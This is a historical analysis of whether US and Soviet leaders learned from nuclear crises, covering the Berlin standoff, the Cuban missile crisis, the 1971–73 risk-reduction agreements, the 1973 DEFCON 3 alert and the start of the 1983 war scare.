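The channel let Kennedy offer a concession privately, but the secrecy also limited what others could learn. Anyone watching saw the Soviet tanks leave first and could reasonably conclude that firmness had won. The United States then stopped its escorts, and the East Germans kept demanding papers. Clay never knew about Bolshakov, so he had no reason to doubt his old lesson. Because there was no record of the talks and only a few people were involved, officials also had little they could have turned into a procedure.

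### Whose beliefs changed

The case for learning is better on the American side. In October, Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote privately to Clay that Washington had "long since decided" that entry to East Berlin was not a vital interest that would justify using force, so the standoff cannot have taught Washington this. The Kennedys may, however, have learned that week that a dispute over a minor right could bring them close to a battle. Their conduct changed soon afterwards in a way that fits this belief, and neither new weapons nor new leaders would explain the change, but a private record of the belief is missing.

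The private evidence suggests that Khrushchev didn't learn restraint from the Berlin crises. Drawing on the records of the Presidium, the Soviet leadership's top committee, Holloway writes that Khrushchev thought it important to increase the pressure on the United States after his setbacks over Berlin. When his colleagues removed him in October 1964, one of them, Polianskii, drafted an indictment that said Khrushchev had tried to frighten the Americans, failed, and damaged Soviet prestige by retreating. This is decent evidence that some Soviet leaders had come to see ultimatums as foolish. But Polianskii wrote it two years after the Cuban missile crisis, to use against a man he wanted to remove, so it can't show what anyone had concluded by 1961.

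By the end of 1961, each government could expect the other to leave its half of Berlin alone, and each had seen enough to know that the expectation was mutual. They had no such understanding about pressure. Khrushchev wanted to apply more of it, and Clay had learned from experience to meet it with force.

### Did Berlin make Cuba more likely?

Kempe and Holloway both connect Berlin with Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba the following year, but they suggest different reasons. Kempe describes the outcome at Checkpoint Charlie as an American retreat on the principle at stake. If Khrushchev saw it that way too, he may have learned that pressure on Kennedy works. In Holloway's account, pressure had failed, and Khrushchev wanted a stronger position from which to apply it. Kempe's version implies that Kennedy should have been firmer over Berlin, whereas in Holloway's, a firm stand pushed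 Khrushchev to take a bigger risk. Holloway has the better evidence, because he relies on Soviet records of what Khrushchev thought.

Berlin did not make Khrushchev cautious. In *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, Weil (2011) looked for when Khrushchev's beliefs changed. He compared two theories, that leaders keep adjusting to their latest success or failure and that only a very large event makes them reconsider, and concluded that the large event was Cuba. Weil also cites a recollection that Soviet negotiators were quite accommodating on a nuclear test ban throughout the Berlin crisis. Khrushchev could evidently compromise when he wanted to, so his threats over Berlin look more like a chosen method than a general hostility to agreement.

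A simpler explanation for the calm that followed, and probably part of the truth, is that the Wall stopped East Germany from losing its people, so Khrushchev no longer needed to press. That would be adaptation, with no change of belief. But the timing does not quite fit. The tanks met at Checkpoint Charlie ten weeks after the Wall went up, and *Confronting Another Axis* (2024) dates the relaxation of the Soviet stance in Europe to November 1962, just after the missile crisis. Gaddis himself later moved in this direction. According to the London Review of Books, his book *We Now Know* treats Cuba as the crisis that completed the superpowers' set of rules, which then lasted for more than twenty years.

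## Learning from fear in the Cuban missile crisis, 1962

After the Berlin crises, Khrushchev still believed he could frighten the United States into concessions. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, he had stopped pressing over Berlin and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. In *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017), the political scientist Michael Cohen argues that new nuclear powers learn through fear, in near-disasters like this one, that their weapons are too dangerous to use as leverage.

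### How fear is supposed to teach

In his 2012 dissertation, *Nuclear proliferation and the use of force*, Cohen traces the recklessness of new nuclear powers to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. On his theory, a leader sees how much a bomb can destroy and assumes that it can win concessions on the same scale. If he makes a threat and the other side gives way, he credits the threat because it comes to mind more easily than other possible causes. He then overestimates how often his threats will work. Khrushchev's reading of Suez fits this well. His son Sergei recalled him learning that "the mere mention of nuclear-armed missiles had a powerful effect".

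Eventually the threats cause a crisis, which gives the leader a much more vivid memory. Having felt close to nuclear war, he now thinks threats are more likely to escalate by accident. Cohen expects him to moderate his nuclear diplomacy and take fewer risks, even on unrelated issues.

In *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, Cohen (2015) describes a different mechanism, in which fear lowers a leader's tolerance for risk. Suppose a leader will issue an ultimatum as long as he puts the chance of war below 5 per cent, and he puts it at 2. Fear could stop him by raising his estimate to 10 or by lowering the risk he will accept to 1. Only the first is learning in Levy's sense, because it changes a belief. The lower tolerance for risk might last only as long as the fear.

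Cohen's psychological evidence comes from experiments in which people took fewer risks after seeing frightening images, such as pictures of snakes or the September 11 attacks. A head of government in a nuclear crisis is in a very different situation. Cohen thinks the effect is stronger in world leaders, but no experiment has tested this.

Cohen adds that fear moderates a leader only if the leader believes he has some control over whether war happens. Someone who thinks war is coming whatever he does gains nothing by being careful. Cohen therefore advised Washington not to threaten Iran with attack if it built a bomb. In *North Korea, Nuclear Weapons, and No Good Options?*, Cohen (2017) applied the same reasoning to Kim Jong Un, predicting that Kim would cause more dangerous crises but would eventually moderate if he felt both fear and some control.

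On this theory, a leader who isn't frightened by a crisis should carry on as before. Berlin fits, because Khrushchev did carry on and, according to Cohen, never feared imminent nuclear war there. Cohen also finds that fear was followed by greater caution in Mao, who evacuated China's leaders from Beijing during the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union, and in Pakistan's president Pervez Musharraf, who "hardly slept" at the end of May 2002.

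Cohen admits that leaders' fear is hard to measure, but argues in a footnote that if scholars can tell from the mobilisations that war was imminent, the leaders who ordered them must have thought so too. This inference seems hasty, since a leader can also order a mobilisation as a bluff. There are better records of whether Khrushchev was afraid.

### Blockade or air strike

On 16 October 1962, Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He and his advisers, a group known as ExComm, at first leaned towards bombing them. But the Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, and the bombs would kill Soviet soldiers. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, which he called a quarantine because a blockade is traditionally an act of war.

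The advantage of the quarantine was that Khrushchev had to make the next move and could make a harmless one, although it did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba. On 25 October, Roger Hilsman, the State Department's head of intelligence, reported that Soviet ships were still turning away and apparently only tankers were holding course, in a note printed in the department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*. The crew of one tanker, the *Bucharest*, had told the Americans when asked that it was carrying petroleum products. In Cohen's terms, the blockade left Khrushchev some control. After an air strike, his main choice would have been how to retaliate.

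Washington and Moscow communicated too slowly to keep up with their ships and aircraft. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full, because the American embassy in Moscow had to translate, encode and transmit it. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled giving his coded cables to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. Khrushchev's letter implied that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States pledged not to invade Cuba. Before Kennedy had replied, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter, which also demanded the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The Americans had to guess which letter represented Soviet policy.

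### The events of 27 October

On Saturday 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without authorisation from Moscow, killing its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. The same day, another U-2, sampling the air near the North Pole for traces of Soviet nuclear tests, lost its way and flew over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles.

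In the Atlantic, American destroyers dropped small practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain thought war might have started and ordered his men to ready the torpedo, but other officers, including Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him down. Other veterans of the submarine force have disputed Orlov's account.

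The submarine B-59 is now probably the best-known near miss of the crisis, but it cannot have taught Kennedy much, because its nuclear torpedo remained secret for decades. He did worry about submarines, though. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) quotes Robert Kennedy's recollection that the minutes after the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the president about the depth charges were "the time of greatest worry to the President". Kennedy still underestimated the danger, because Washington also did not know that the Soviet Union had brought nearly 100 tactical nuclear weapons to Cuba, a figure given in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

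Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen wrote in 1965 that the president had later put the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war at "between one out of three and even". This is Sorensen's recollection of how likely war had felt to Kennedy, and we have no earlier estimate from Kennedy to compare it with. Sorensen was also not a neutral witness. In 1989 he admitted that he had cut an explicit reference to the deal over Turkey when he edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis. Still, it would be odd to invent such a high figure, and Cohen's theory requires only that Kennedy believed it. What the true odds were and how much luck helped avoid war are separate questions.

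Khrushchev's fear is better documented. Cohen quotes him telling the Presidium that "we started out and then got afraid", and that an American attack and a Soviet response could turn into a big war. His ally Castro also alarmed him by writing that an invasion was coming within 24 hours and that the Soviet Union should fire its nuclear missiles if the Americans attacked. Khrushchev said two days after the crisis that he and his colleagues had been "completely aghast".

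### The Jupiter trade

That Saturday evening Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin alone at the Justice Department. Dobrynin reported the conversation to Moscow the same night in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). Kennedy warned that if American planes began to fire back over Cuba, "a chain reaction will quickly start that will be very hard to stop". He said that bombing the missile bases might kill Soviet specialists, that Moscow would respond somewhere in Europe, and that millions of Americans and Russians would die.

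Dobrynin asked about the missiles in Turkey. Robert Kennedy replied that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty, but would need four to five months to withdraw them and could say nothing in public, because an announcement would tear NATO apart. Kennedy wanted an answer by the next day, though he called this a request, not an ultimatum. He gave Dobrynin the number of a direct telephone line to the White House.

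The cable is excellent evidence of what the Kennedys wanted Khrushchev to hear, but we should read it with some care because they had a reason to make it sound as if they were losing control of the situation. Robert Kennedy even mentioned, as if in passing, generals who were "itching for a fight". On the other hand, Dobrynin wrote that he had never seen Kennedy so upset. In his memoirs, which the National Security Archive sets beside the cable, Khrushchev recalled Robert Kennedy warning that the American military might overthrow the president, but nothing like that appears in Dobrynin's text. Blanton (2024), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn’t What It Used to Be*, blames part of the trouble with the sources on participants who had an interest in manipulating the record.

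On the morning of 28 October, Khrushchev announced on the radio that he was withdrawing the missiles. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1962) reports that two days later Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the president confirmed the "understanding" on Turkey, but handed back a letter from Khrushchev on the subject and asked to keep the exchange confidential and oral. The US Air Force began dismantling the Jupiters in April 1963, roughly on schedule, and according to the National Security Archive (2023), its leaders did not know they were carrying out a bargain.

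Each leader thus learned that the other would keep an important promise he could have denied making. Very few other people could learn this. Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, count nine American officials who knew of the deal, so most of those who later drew lessons from the crisis did not know how it had ended.

### The speech, the hotline and the test ban

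In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy said that nuclear powers must avoid confrontations that force an adversary to choose "either a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war". *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) quotes this passage as evidence of what the crisis had taught him. Eight months earlier, he had put Khrushchev in something close to that position, then softened it with a secret concession. In the same speech, he also announced that talks on a test ban would open in Moscow and that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere.

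Ten days later, in Geneva, the two governments signed the memorandum that set up the hotline, less than eight months after the crisis. It was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone usually shown in films. The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. Writing avoids the risk of mishearing and gives the reader some time to think before answering. The link went into service on 30 August.

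Both governments had already raised the need for faster communications at the Geneva disarmament talks in 1962, before the crisis, but the crisis probably made it urgent. The hotline addressed a specific problem that both leaders had just experienced, and it is hard to think of another reason they would have agreed to it in the summer of 1963.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty is weaker evidence of learning from the crisis. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. Talks on a complete ban had stalled because Khrushchev offered only two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Americans wanted at least seven. Leaving out underground tests, the hardest to detect from abroad, allowed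 the negotiators to finish in less than two weeks.

Fear may have helped bring about the test ban treaty, but there were other reasons to sign it. Fallout worried the public in many countries, and both superpowers had recently completed large series of atmospheric tests. Weil weighs learning against other explanations, including the nuclear balance, Soviet domestic politics and the quarrel with China. The quarrel with China looks like the strongest alternative. Soviet and Chinese officials were holding bitter talks in Moscow that July, and Khrushchev had little left to lose in Beijing by dealing with the West. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, since both sides went on testing underground.

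### Simple and complex learning in the two leaders

Kennedy's simple learning is the easier to document. Burr and Nuti publish a memorandum that his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote on 13 December 1962 after talking to the president. It describes a plan to persuade Italy and Turkey that the Jupiters were obsolete, had been dangerous during the Cuban crisis and would be dangerous in future crises. Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean would replace them. Kennedy still wanted to protect his allies with nuclear missiles, but with ones that were much harder to attack. The argument for removing the Jupiters was a convenient cover story, but Bundy later maintained that it was also true, and that the crisis had convinced Kennedy for good that he did not want them there.

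The case for complex learning is that Kennedy came to see giving Khrushchev a way out as in America's interest. The speech fits this, and so does Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* (1969), which has a chapter on "placing ourselves in the other country's shoes". But a speech is weak evidence, and Sorensen had edited the book. President Kennedy had also offered a private concession to get the Soviet tanks away from Checkpoint Charlie in 1961, so he can't have learned this from Cuba a year later.

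Cuba may have changed Kennedy's view of how wars start. During the Berlin crisis, he could still think that war would come only if he or Khrushchev chose it. In October 1962 he saw pilots and local commanders do things that neither leader had ordered. The danger was not entirely new to him. Robert Kennedy recalled that the president had recently read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, about how governments stumbled into war in 1914, and talked during the crisis about not repeating it. This is some evidence against Cohen's claim that reading history does not make leaders cautious, since Kennedy seems to have learned at least what to fear from a book.

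According to minutes that the National Security Archive published, Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný on 30 October that they had been "truly on the verge of war". He also claimed victory, because he had extracted an American promise not to invade Cuba, and described imperialism as a tiger that could give you "a nice bite in the backside". In January 1963 he wrote to Castro offering Soviet help to turn Cuba into a "brilliant star" for the workers of Latin America and Africa. This is simple learning, because he wanted to win the contest with capitalism as much as before but had concluded that missiles in Cuba were a bad way to do it.

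We also have to allow for Khrushchev's motives. He misled Novotný about Turkey, and he was pleased that the world now saw him as the man who had saved the peace. His remark in December that "of course I was scared" suited that image. His admission to the Presidium that he had lost his nerve is more persuasive, because he had nothing obvious to gain from it.

As evidence of complex learning, Cohen cites how widely Khrushchev's conduct changed. Khrushchev did not try to put the missiles back, accepted the situation in West Berlin, made concessions on the test ban and settled for less in Iraq and Laos. Cohen argues that military power cannot explain this, because the military balance hardly changed in those months and Kennedy could not have stopped Khrushchev from issuing another ultimatum. This is a good argument but a limited one, because the Berlin Wall had already removed much of the reason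 for an ultimatum over the city.

*MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2017) argues instead that Khrushchev regarded nuclear war as too dangerous to wage, and that this showed less in his foreign policy or military doctrine than in his determination to avoid war when it became possible. If so, his retreat from Cuba reflected a belief he already held. But that belief had not stopped him from making threats over Berlin. Cuba seems to have weakened his confidence that such threats were safe. That would make his learning complex in one respect, since he revised a view about cause and effect, even though his larger goals did not change.

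### After Kennedy and Khrushchev

If caution comes from personal fear, it should have ended when the two leaders left office, which both did within two years of the crisis. Cohen (2018), in *Fear and loathing*, argues that the effect extends to leaders' successors because they will probably have been frightened as well.

This works quite well for Moscow. Brezhnev and Kosygin, who took over from Khrushchev, had both been in the Presidium during the crisis, and Brezhnev stayed in power until 1982. It works less well for Washington. Lyndon Johnson had sat in ExComm and could bring the fear with him into office, but Burr and Nuti note that nobody told him about the Jupiter trade, so he didn't know that a concession had helped to end the crisis.

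Richard Nixon, who followed him, had spent October 1962 running for governor of California. In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping to alarm Moscow into pressing North Vietnam. Cohen could reply that his theory concerns new nuclear powers that want to change the status quo, and the United States was neither new nor, in his sense, revisionist. But Nixon's alert is what we would expect if the lesson depends on having taken part in the crisis.

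Pakistan raises the same doubt. Cohen credits Musharraf's fright in 2002 with the decline of violence in Kashmir, where deaths fell from more than 4,500 in 2001 to almost their pre-1990 level by 2012. Musharraf resigned in August 2008. That November, gunmen from a Pakistan-based militant group attacked Mumbai, and in May 2025 India and Pakistan fired missiles at each other for four days. It is disputed how much of this violence Pakistan's later leaders wanted, but the caution of 2002 did not end the conflict.

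The hotline lasted better. Johnson and Kosygin, whose predecessors had set it up, used it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967 to explain what their navies were doing in the Mediterranean.

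## Written agreements and the nuclear alert of 1973

The hotline agreement between Kennedy and Khrushchev outlasted both leaders. Between 1971 and 1973, Washington and Moscow signed four more agreements meant to stop incidents and crises from turning into war. Four months after the last was signed, the United States put its nuclear forces on alert to warn off the Soviet Union.

### What writing adds to a tacit rule

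Two navies may both sense that their ships should keep apart, but an officer can complain more effectively by citing an article both governments have signed. A written agreement can also require officials to meet regularly, so they discuss small breaches before these grow into disputes. A new president inherits the text and the meetings even if he never felt the danger that led to them.

Written agreements rarely include everything the parties have agreed. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) borrows the historian Marc Trachtenberg's phrase "a web of understandings" to describe the unwritten agreements behind the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The treaty's text covered only nuclear tests, but the parties also understood that Moscow would leave West Berlin alone and West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons. A successor who read only the treaty would not have known about these understandings.

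Another benefit of such agreements, according to Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), is that they can create an expectation that diplomacy will continue during a crisis.

### Procedures for accidents and for ships

The first of the four, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement, came out of a working group at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The two governments signed it on 30 September 1971. The text in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* required each government to tell the other immediately about any accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. Each also had to report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems if they could create such a risk, and to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its territory towards the other. They would normally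 send urgent messages by the hotline. But neither government had to give notice or a reason when it deliberately raised the readiness of its nuclear forces.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more frequent problem. Throughout the 1960s, American and Soviet ships had bumped each other and their aircraft had made mock attacks. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that in May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes over the American carrier *Essex*, and that the bomber's whole crew died. Washington had proposed talks two months before the crash, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970.

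The agreement required ships to stay clear of each other's formations, use recognised signals, and refrain from simulating attacks or shining lights onto the other side's bridge. Pilots had to take care near ships launching or recovering aircraft. The American negotiators wanted general rules of conduct instead of fixed distances, and the U.S. Naval Institute reports that agreement was possible only because Moscow gave way on this. The Americans also insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

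Complaints went through the naval attachés in each capital, and the two navies met every year to review what had happened. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the first of these meetings led to a protocol in May 1973 that banned simulated attacks on non-military ships.

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. The Soviet navy was expanding at the time, which should have led to more encounters. Some of the fall may reflect better relations in the early 1970s. But in 1983, when most of the US-Soviet relationship was in a terrible state, John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said this part of it was "getting better rather than worse".

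McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, studied three earlier attempts at nuclear cooperation and concluded that such cooperation lasts longer when neither side expects to gain on the other, when leaders think in the long term and when cheating is hard to hide. The naval agreement, which some people now want to copy for AI, fits the first and last conditions well. Neither navy gained by losing aircraft, and a captain could see for himself when a destroyer was aiming its guns at him. The agreement also appealed to the Soviet navy because, as Pedrozo points out, it raised the navy's prestige at home and abroad.

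### General promises

The other two agreements were much vaguer. Nixon and Brezhnev signed one of them, the Basic Principles of Relations, in Moscow on 29 May 1972. According to *A Tale of Two Fleets* (Goldstein and Zhukov, 2004), relations were to rest on reciprocity and restraint, and attempts by either side to gain a unilateral advantage at the other's expense were inconsistent with that.

The *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War*, signed in Washington on 22 June 1973, committed the two governments not to threaten or use force against each other, each other's allies or third countries where this might endanger peace. If a risk of nuclear conflict appeared in their relations, they had to "immediately enter into urgent consultations". But the agreement did not limit the right of self-defence or commitments to allies, so a government could usually cite the text to justify a threat.

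It is also hard to tell when either side has broken a promise like this. Both superpowers were seeking advantages in the Middle East, and each could describe its efforts as support for a friendly state. The first test came on 4 October 1973, when Moscow learned that Egypt and Syria would attack Israel within days. The Soviet squadron in the Mediterranean moved to evacuate Soviet families, but Moscow did not warn Washington. It is arguable whether the promise required a warning, since the coming war was not obviously a nuclear risk.

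### The secret alert of October 1969

Nixon had already used nuclear readiness as a signal once, in the October 1969 alert over Vietnam. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), by the political scientist Scott Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri, describes the alert as an attempt to make Moscow think he might do something reckless. The military raised its readiness in ways that Soviet intelligence would notice but the American public would not. Late that month, bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols over Alaska. Most of the commanders who carried out the orders did not know their purpose.

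There is no good evidence that Moscow put new pressure on North Vietnam as a result. Moscow had no easy way to know what Nixon wanted, and Soviet officers could have connected the alert with their country's ongoing border conflict with China instead. Nixon ordered the alert only seven years after the Cuban missile crisis, evidently thinking he could safely imitate preparations for nuclear war.

### The night of 24–25 October 1973

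On 22 October 1973, with Israel winning the war, the UN Security Council called for a ceasefire that Kissinger, now secretary of state, had negotiated in Moscow. The fighting continued, and Israeli forces tightened their hold around Egypt's Third Army near Suez. The National Security Archive has published documents that include what it calls Kissinger's "virtual green light" for Israel to violate the ceasefire.

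Brezhnev protested by hotline on 23 October. His message reached Washington at 12:36 p.m., according to a note on the *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973), and Nixon replied at 1:10. In 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters had taken nearly twelve hours to arrive.

The message that caused the alert came at ten the following evening. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev (1973) proposed that the two countries send troops to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. He wrote that if Nixon refused, he would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". He presented the joint force as a good example of their understanding that the two countries would act together.

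Kissinger took it as a threat. Twenty minutes later he told Alexander Haig, Nixon's chief of staff, that Moscow would not have "taken on a functioning President". The Watergate scandal had brought Nixon close to impeachment, and both men thought the Soviets were exploiting it.

They then met in the White House with the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nixon was not there. The vice-president had resigned two weeks earlier and Congress had not yet confirmed his successor, so nobody in the room held elected office. Nixon recalled in his memoirs, quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2014), that he told Haig and Kissinger to meet and plan a firm response, because "we needed action, even the shock of a military alert". Kissinger recalled in *Years of Upheaval* (1982) that he asked Haig whether to wake the president and that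 Haig said no. Kissinger's version seems more likely, because Nixon had good reason to want to seem in charge, although Nixon may well have approved of a strong response in general.

The group put American forces around the world on DEFCON 3. It sent Brezhnev a reply in Nixon's name only afterwards, shortly before six in the morning. According to Kissinger's memoirs, the reply warned that unilateral action would violate the Basic Principles and the agreement signed in June. Washington was citing the new promises against Moscow, although it had promised to consult Moscow urgently and had alerted its own nuclear forces before answering Brezhnev.

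Viktor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's discussions, wrote in *Inside the Kremlin During the Yom Kippur War* (1995) that the alert surprised and angered its members. Some wanted a military response, but none wanted a war with the United States over Egypt, and Brezhnev suggested ignoring the alert. *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* (Dobrynin, 1973) reproduces his letter to Nixon of 25 October, which does not mention the alert. Brezhnev wrote that he had sent 70 observers to Egypt and was glad to work with the American observers. Kissinger told Dobrynin he had hoped for such an answer but had not been completely sure of it.

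### Two fleets in the Mediterranean

The naval agreement faced a longer and harder test. On 19 October Admiral Daniel Murphy, who commanded the US Sixth Fleet, signalled to his Soviet counterpart, Yevgenii Volobuyev, to stop aiming guns and missiles at American ships, as the agreement required. Volobuyev's staff thought American aircraft were breaking the agreement just as much. But the State Department complained too, and the naval staff in Moscow ordered Volobuyev's squadron to comply more closely.

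This improvement ended on 26 October, the day after the ground fighting stopped, when the Soviet squadron began practising attacks using the American carriers as targets. The two navies had agreed not to simulate attacks. Pedrozo writes that there were no serious incidents that autumn, partly because of the agreement, but this is true only of collisions and shooting.

Goldstein and Zhukov, who used the diary of Yevgenii Semenov, an officer on Volobuyev's staff, think the crisis at sea was at its worst in the last days of October, when the public believed it was over. By 31 October the Soviets had 96 vessels in the Mediterranean and the Americans had 60. Washington had told its carriers to stay south of Crete as a signal of concern, which left them vulnerable because they were easy to track. The Soviet ships were unlikely to survive an air attack, so they would have had to fire before the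 carriers launched their planes. Apart from the submarines, neither fleet could expect to fight effectively unless it struck first.

This recreated at sea the danger the superpowers had faced with bombers in the 1950s. Murphy later said that if he had detected Soviet preparations to strike, he would have had no time to consult Washington, according to The World's *The little-known US-Soviet confrontation during Yom Kippur War* (2012). Secure missiles at home did not remove the temptation to shoot first at sea. The agreement also did not cover third parties, and a Soviet minesweeper and landing ship had already fired at Israeli jets on 16 October. The tension fell only after Washington let the carriers move west on 30 October, as Murphy had suggested several days earlier.

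### Did the alert work?

Barry Blechman and Douglas Hart argued in *The Political Utility of Nuclear Weapons* (1982) that the alert had some political use because it showed Moscow how much Washington thought was at stake and reminded Soviet leaders that a clash between the two countries' forces could escalate beyond either side's control.

The alert's effect is hard to judge because several things happened on 25 October. Washington pressed Israel hard to stop, and Israel did. The Soviet Union accepted a UN force that excluded both superpowers. Since Brezhnev had mainly wanted to save the Egyptian army, he might have held back without any alert.

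Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein went further in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994). They interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that Moscow had not intended to send troops to fight, and that the alert was therefore unnecessary as well as dangerous. The officials spoke years later and may have preferred to remember their government as prudent. Goldstein and Zhukov found more Soviet willingness to intervene. Seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert, and Moscow reportedly called off a landing near the Suez Canal at the last minute. But the landing force consisted at least partly of volunteers from ships' crews, which suggests improvisation more than a settled plan. The airborne alert is more worrying, although it too may have been a signal.

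The pressure on Israel probably did more to end the crisis than the alert, because it addressed Brezhnev's complaint. The alert may have helped, but nobody in Washington could know that it was needed or that Moscow would ignore it.

In *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985), Sagan studied American alerts in 1960, 1962 and 1973 and found that civilian leaders often poorly understood what their orders would set in motion. In May 1960, for example, the defence secretary asked from Paris for a quiet check on readiness, and his request led to a worldwide alert that the public noticed. Once forces are on alert, local commanders make more of the decisions, and each side may mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Sagan thought the danger would be greatest if both superpowers fully alerted their nuclear forces at the same time, which they had never done.

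### What had lasted since 1962

The first two of the four questions about learning are easiest to answer for the navies. Officers on both sides came to see harassment as more dangerous than useful, and they changed their conduct in peacetime. Each side could also observe the other's changes and discuss them with it once a year, so this is a good case of shared learning. The learning was limited, though, because Soviet commanders set the rules aside when they thought they might have to fight.

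The answers for the political leaders are less encouraging. Kissinger's call to Haig is excellent private evidence of what he believed that night, but the belief concerned Soviet opportunism, not how crises get out of control. Nixon thought an alert could convey what words could not. The Kennedys had warned Dobrynin of a chain reaction in 1962, but Washington had lost some of that fear by 1973.

Soviet restraint is consistent with Moscow having learned from the Cuban missile crisis, but we have no record of a belief that changed. It is also unclear whether the two sides' lessons from 1973 were compatible, since Kissinger could conclude that firmness had worked while Brezhnev's colleagues could conclude that Washington had panicked.

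As in 1962, the leaders kept writing to each other, and each left the other a way to cooperate without admitting defeat. In a later message, *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon promised to take up with Israel the supply of food, medicine and blood to the trapped Egyptian soldiers.

Afterwards, Schlesinger asked the CIA who would have won a naval battle. The CIA's *Outcomes of Hypothetical US-Soviet Naval Engagements During the 1973 Middle East Crisis* (1974) assumed that the fighting would have stayed local and non-nuclear, because the question was otherwise almost impossible to analyse. The US Air Force later made the alert harder to study. An official history it released in 2009 treated the move to DEFCON 3 as a secret, although historians had known about it for decades, according to the National Security Archive.

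The naval agreement lasted better. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* records that eleven other NATO countries signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union. American and Russian officers were still holding the annual review on 25 May 2021, exactly forty-nine years after the signing, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

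## One-sided and shared learning in the war scare of 1983

In the autumn of 1983, twenty-one years after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow had a hotline and several agreements on avoiding accidents. Leaders on both sides regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe. Yet Soviet intelligence officers had orders to look for signs of an American surprise attack, and most American analysts did not believe that anyone in Moscow seriously feared one.

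Deciding never to start a nuclear war makes a government safer only if its rival knows about the decision. The rival has to infer intentions from missiles, exercises and speeches, so it may still fear an attack even after both sides have become careful. If Moscow fears a first strike that Washington would never order, it may put its forces on alert, and Washington may take the alert for a threat. Washington could offer reassurance, but only if it realises that Moscow is worried. In *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, examined how American intelligence had handled this problem. In a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, the board found that analysts had made an "especially grave error" by assuming that Soviet leaders must know, as Washington did, that the United States was not going to start a world war.

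### The search for signs of an attack

Senior Soviet commanders had lived through Germany's surprise attack in 1941 and were determined not to be caught off guard again. New American weapons gave them reason to worry. The accurate MX and Trident D-5 missiles might destroy most Soviet missiles in a first strike, and the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield Reagan proposed in March 1983, might stop the rest, leaving the Soviet Union without a second-strike capability. These weapons were years from being ready, but Pershing II missiles, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes, were due in West Germany at the end of 1983.

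In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The resulting programme, RYaN, took its name from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (Miles, 2020) describes the signs that its designers had in mind, including unusually full car parks at government buildings, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and museums moving their collections to safety. One such sign means little, but the KGB hoped that a computer could weigh hundreds of them together and detect an attack in time.

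This method encouraged alarming reports. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that stations abroad had to pass on worrying information even if they did not believe it. Moscow could then treat the reports as confirmation and ask for more, which the advisory board called a "self-reinforcing cycle".

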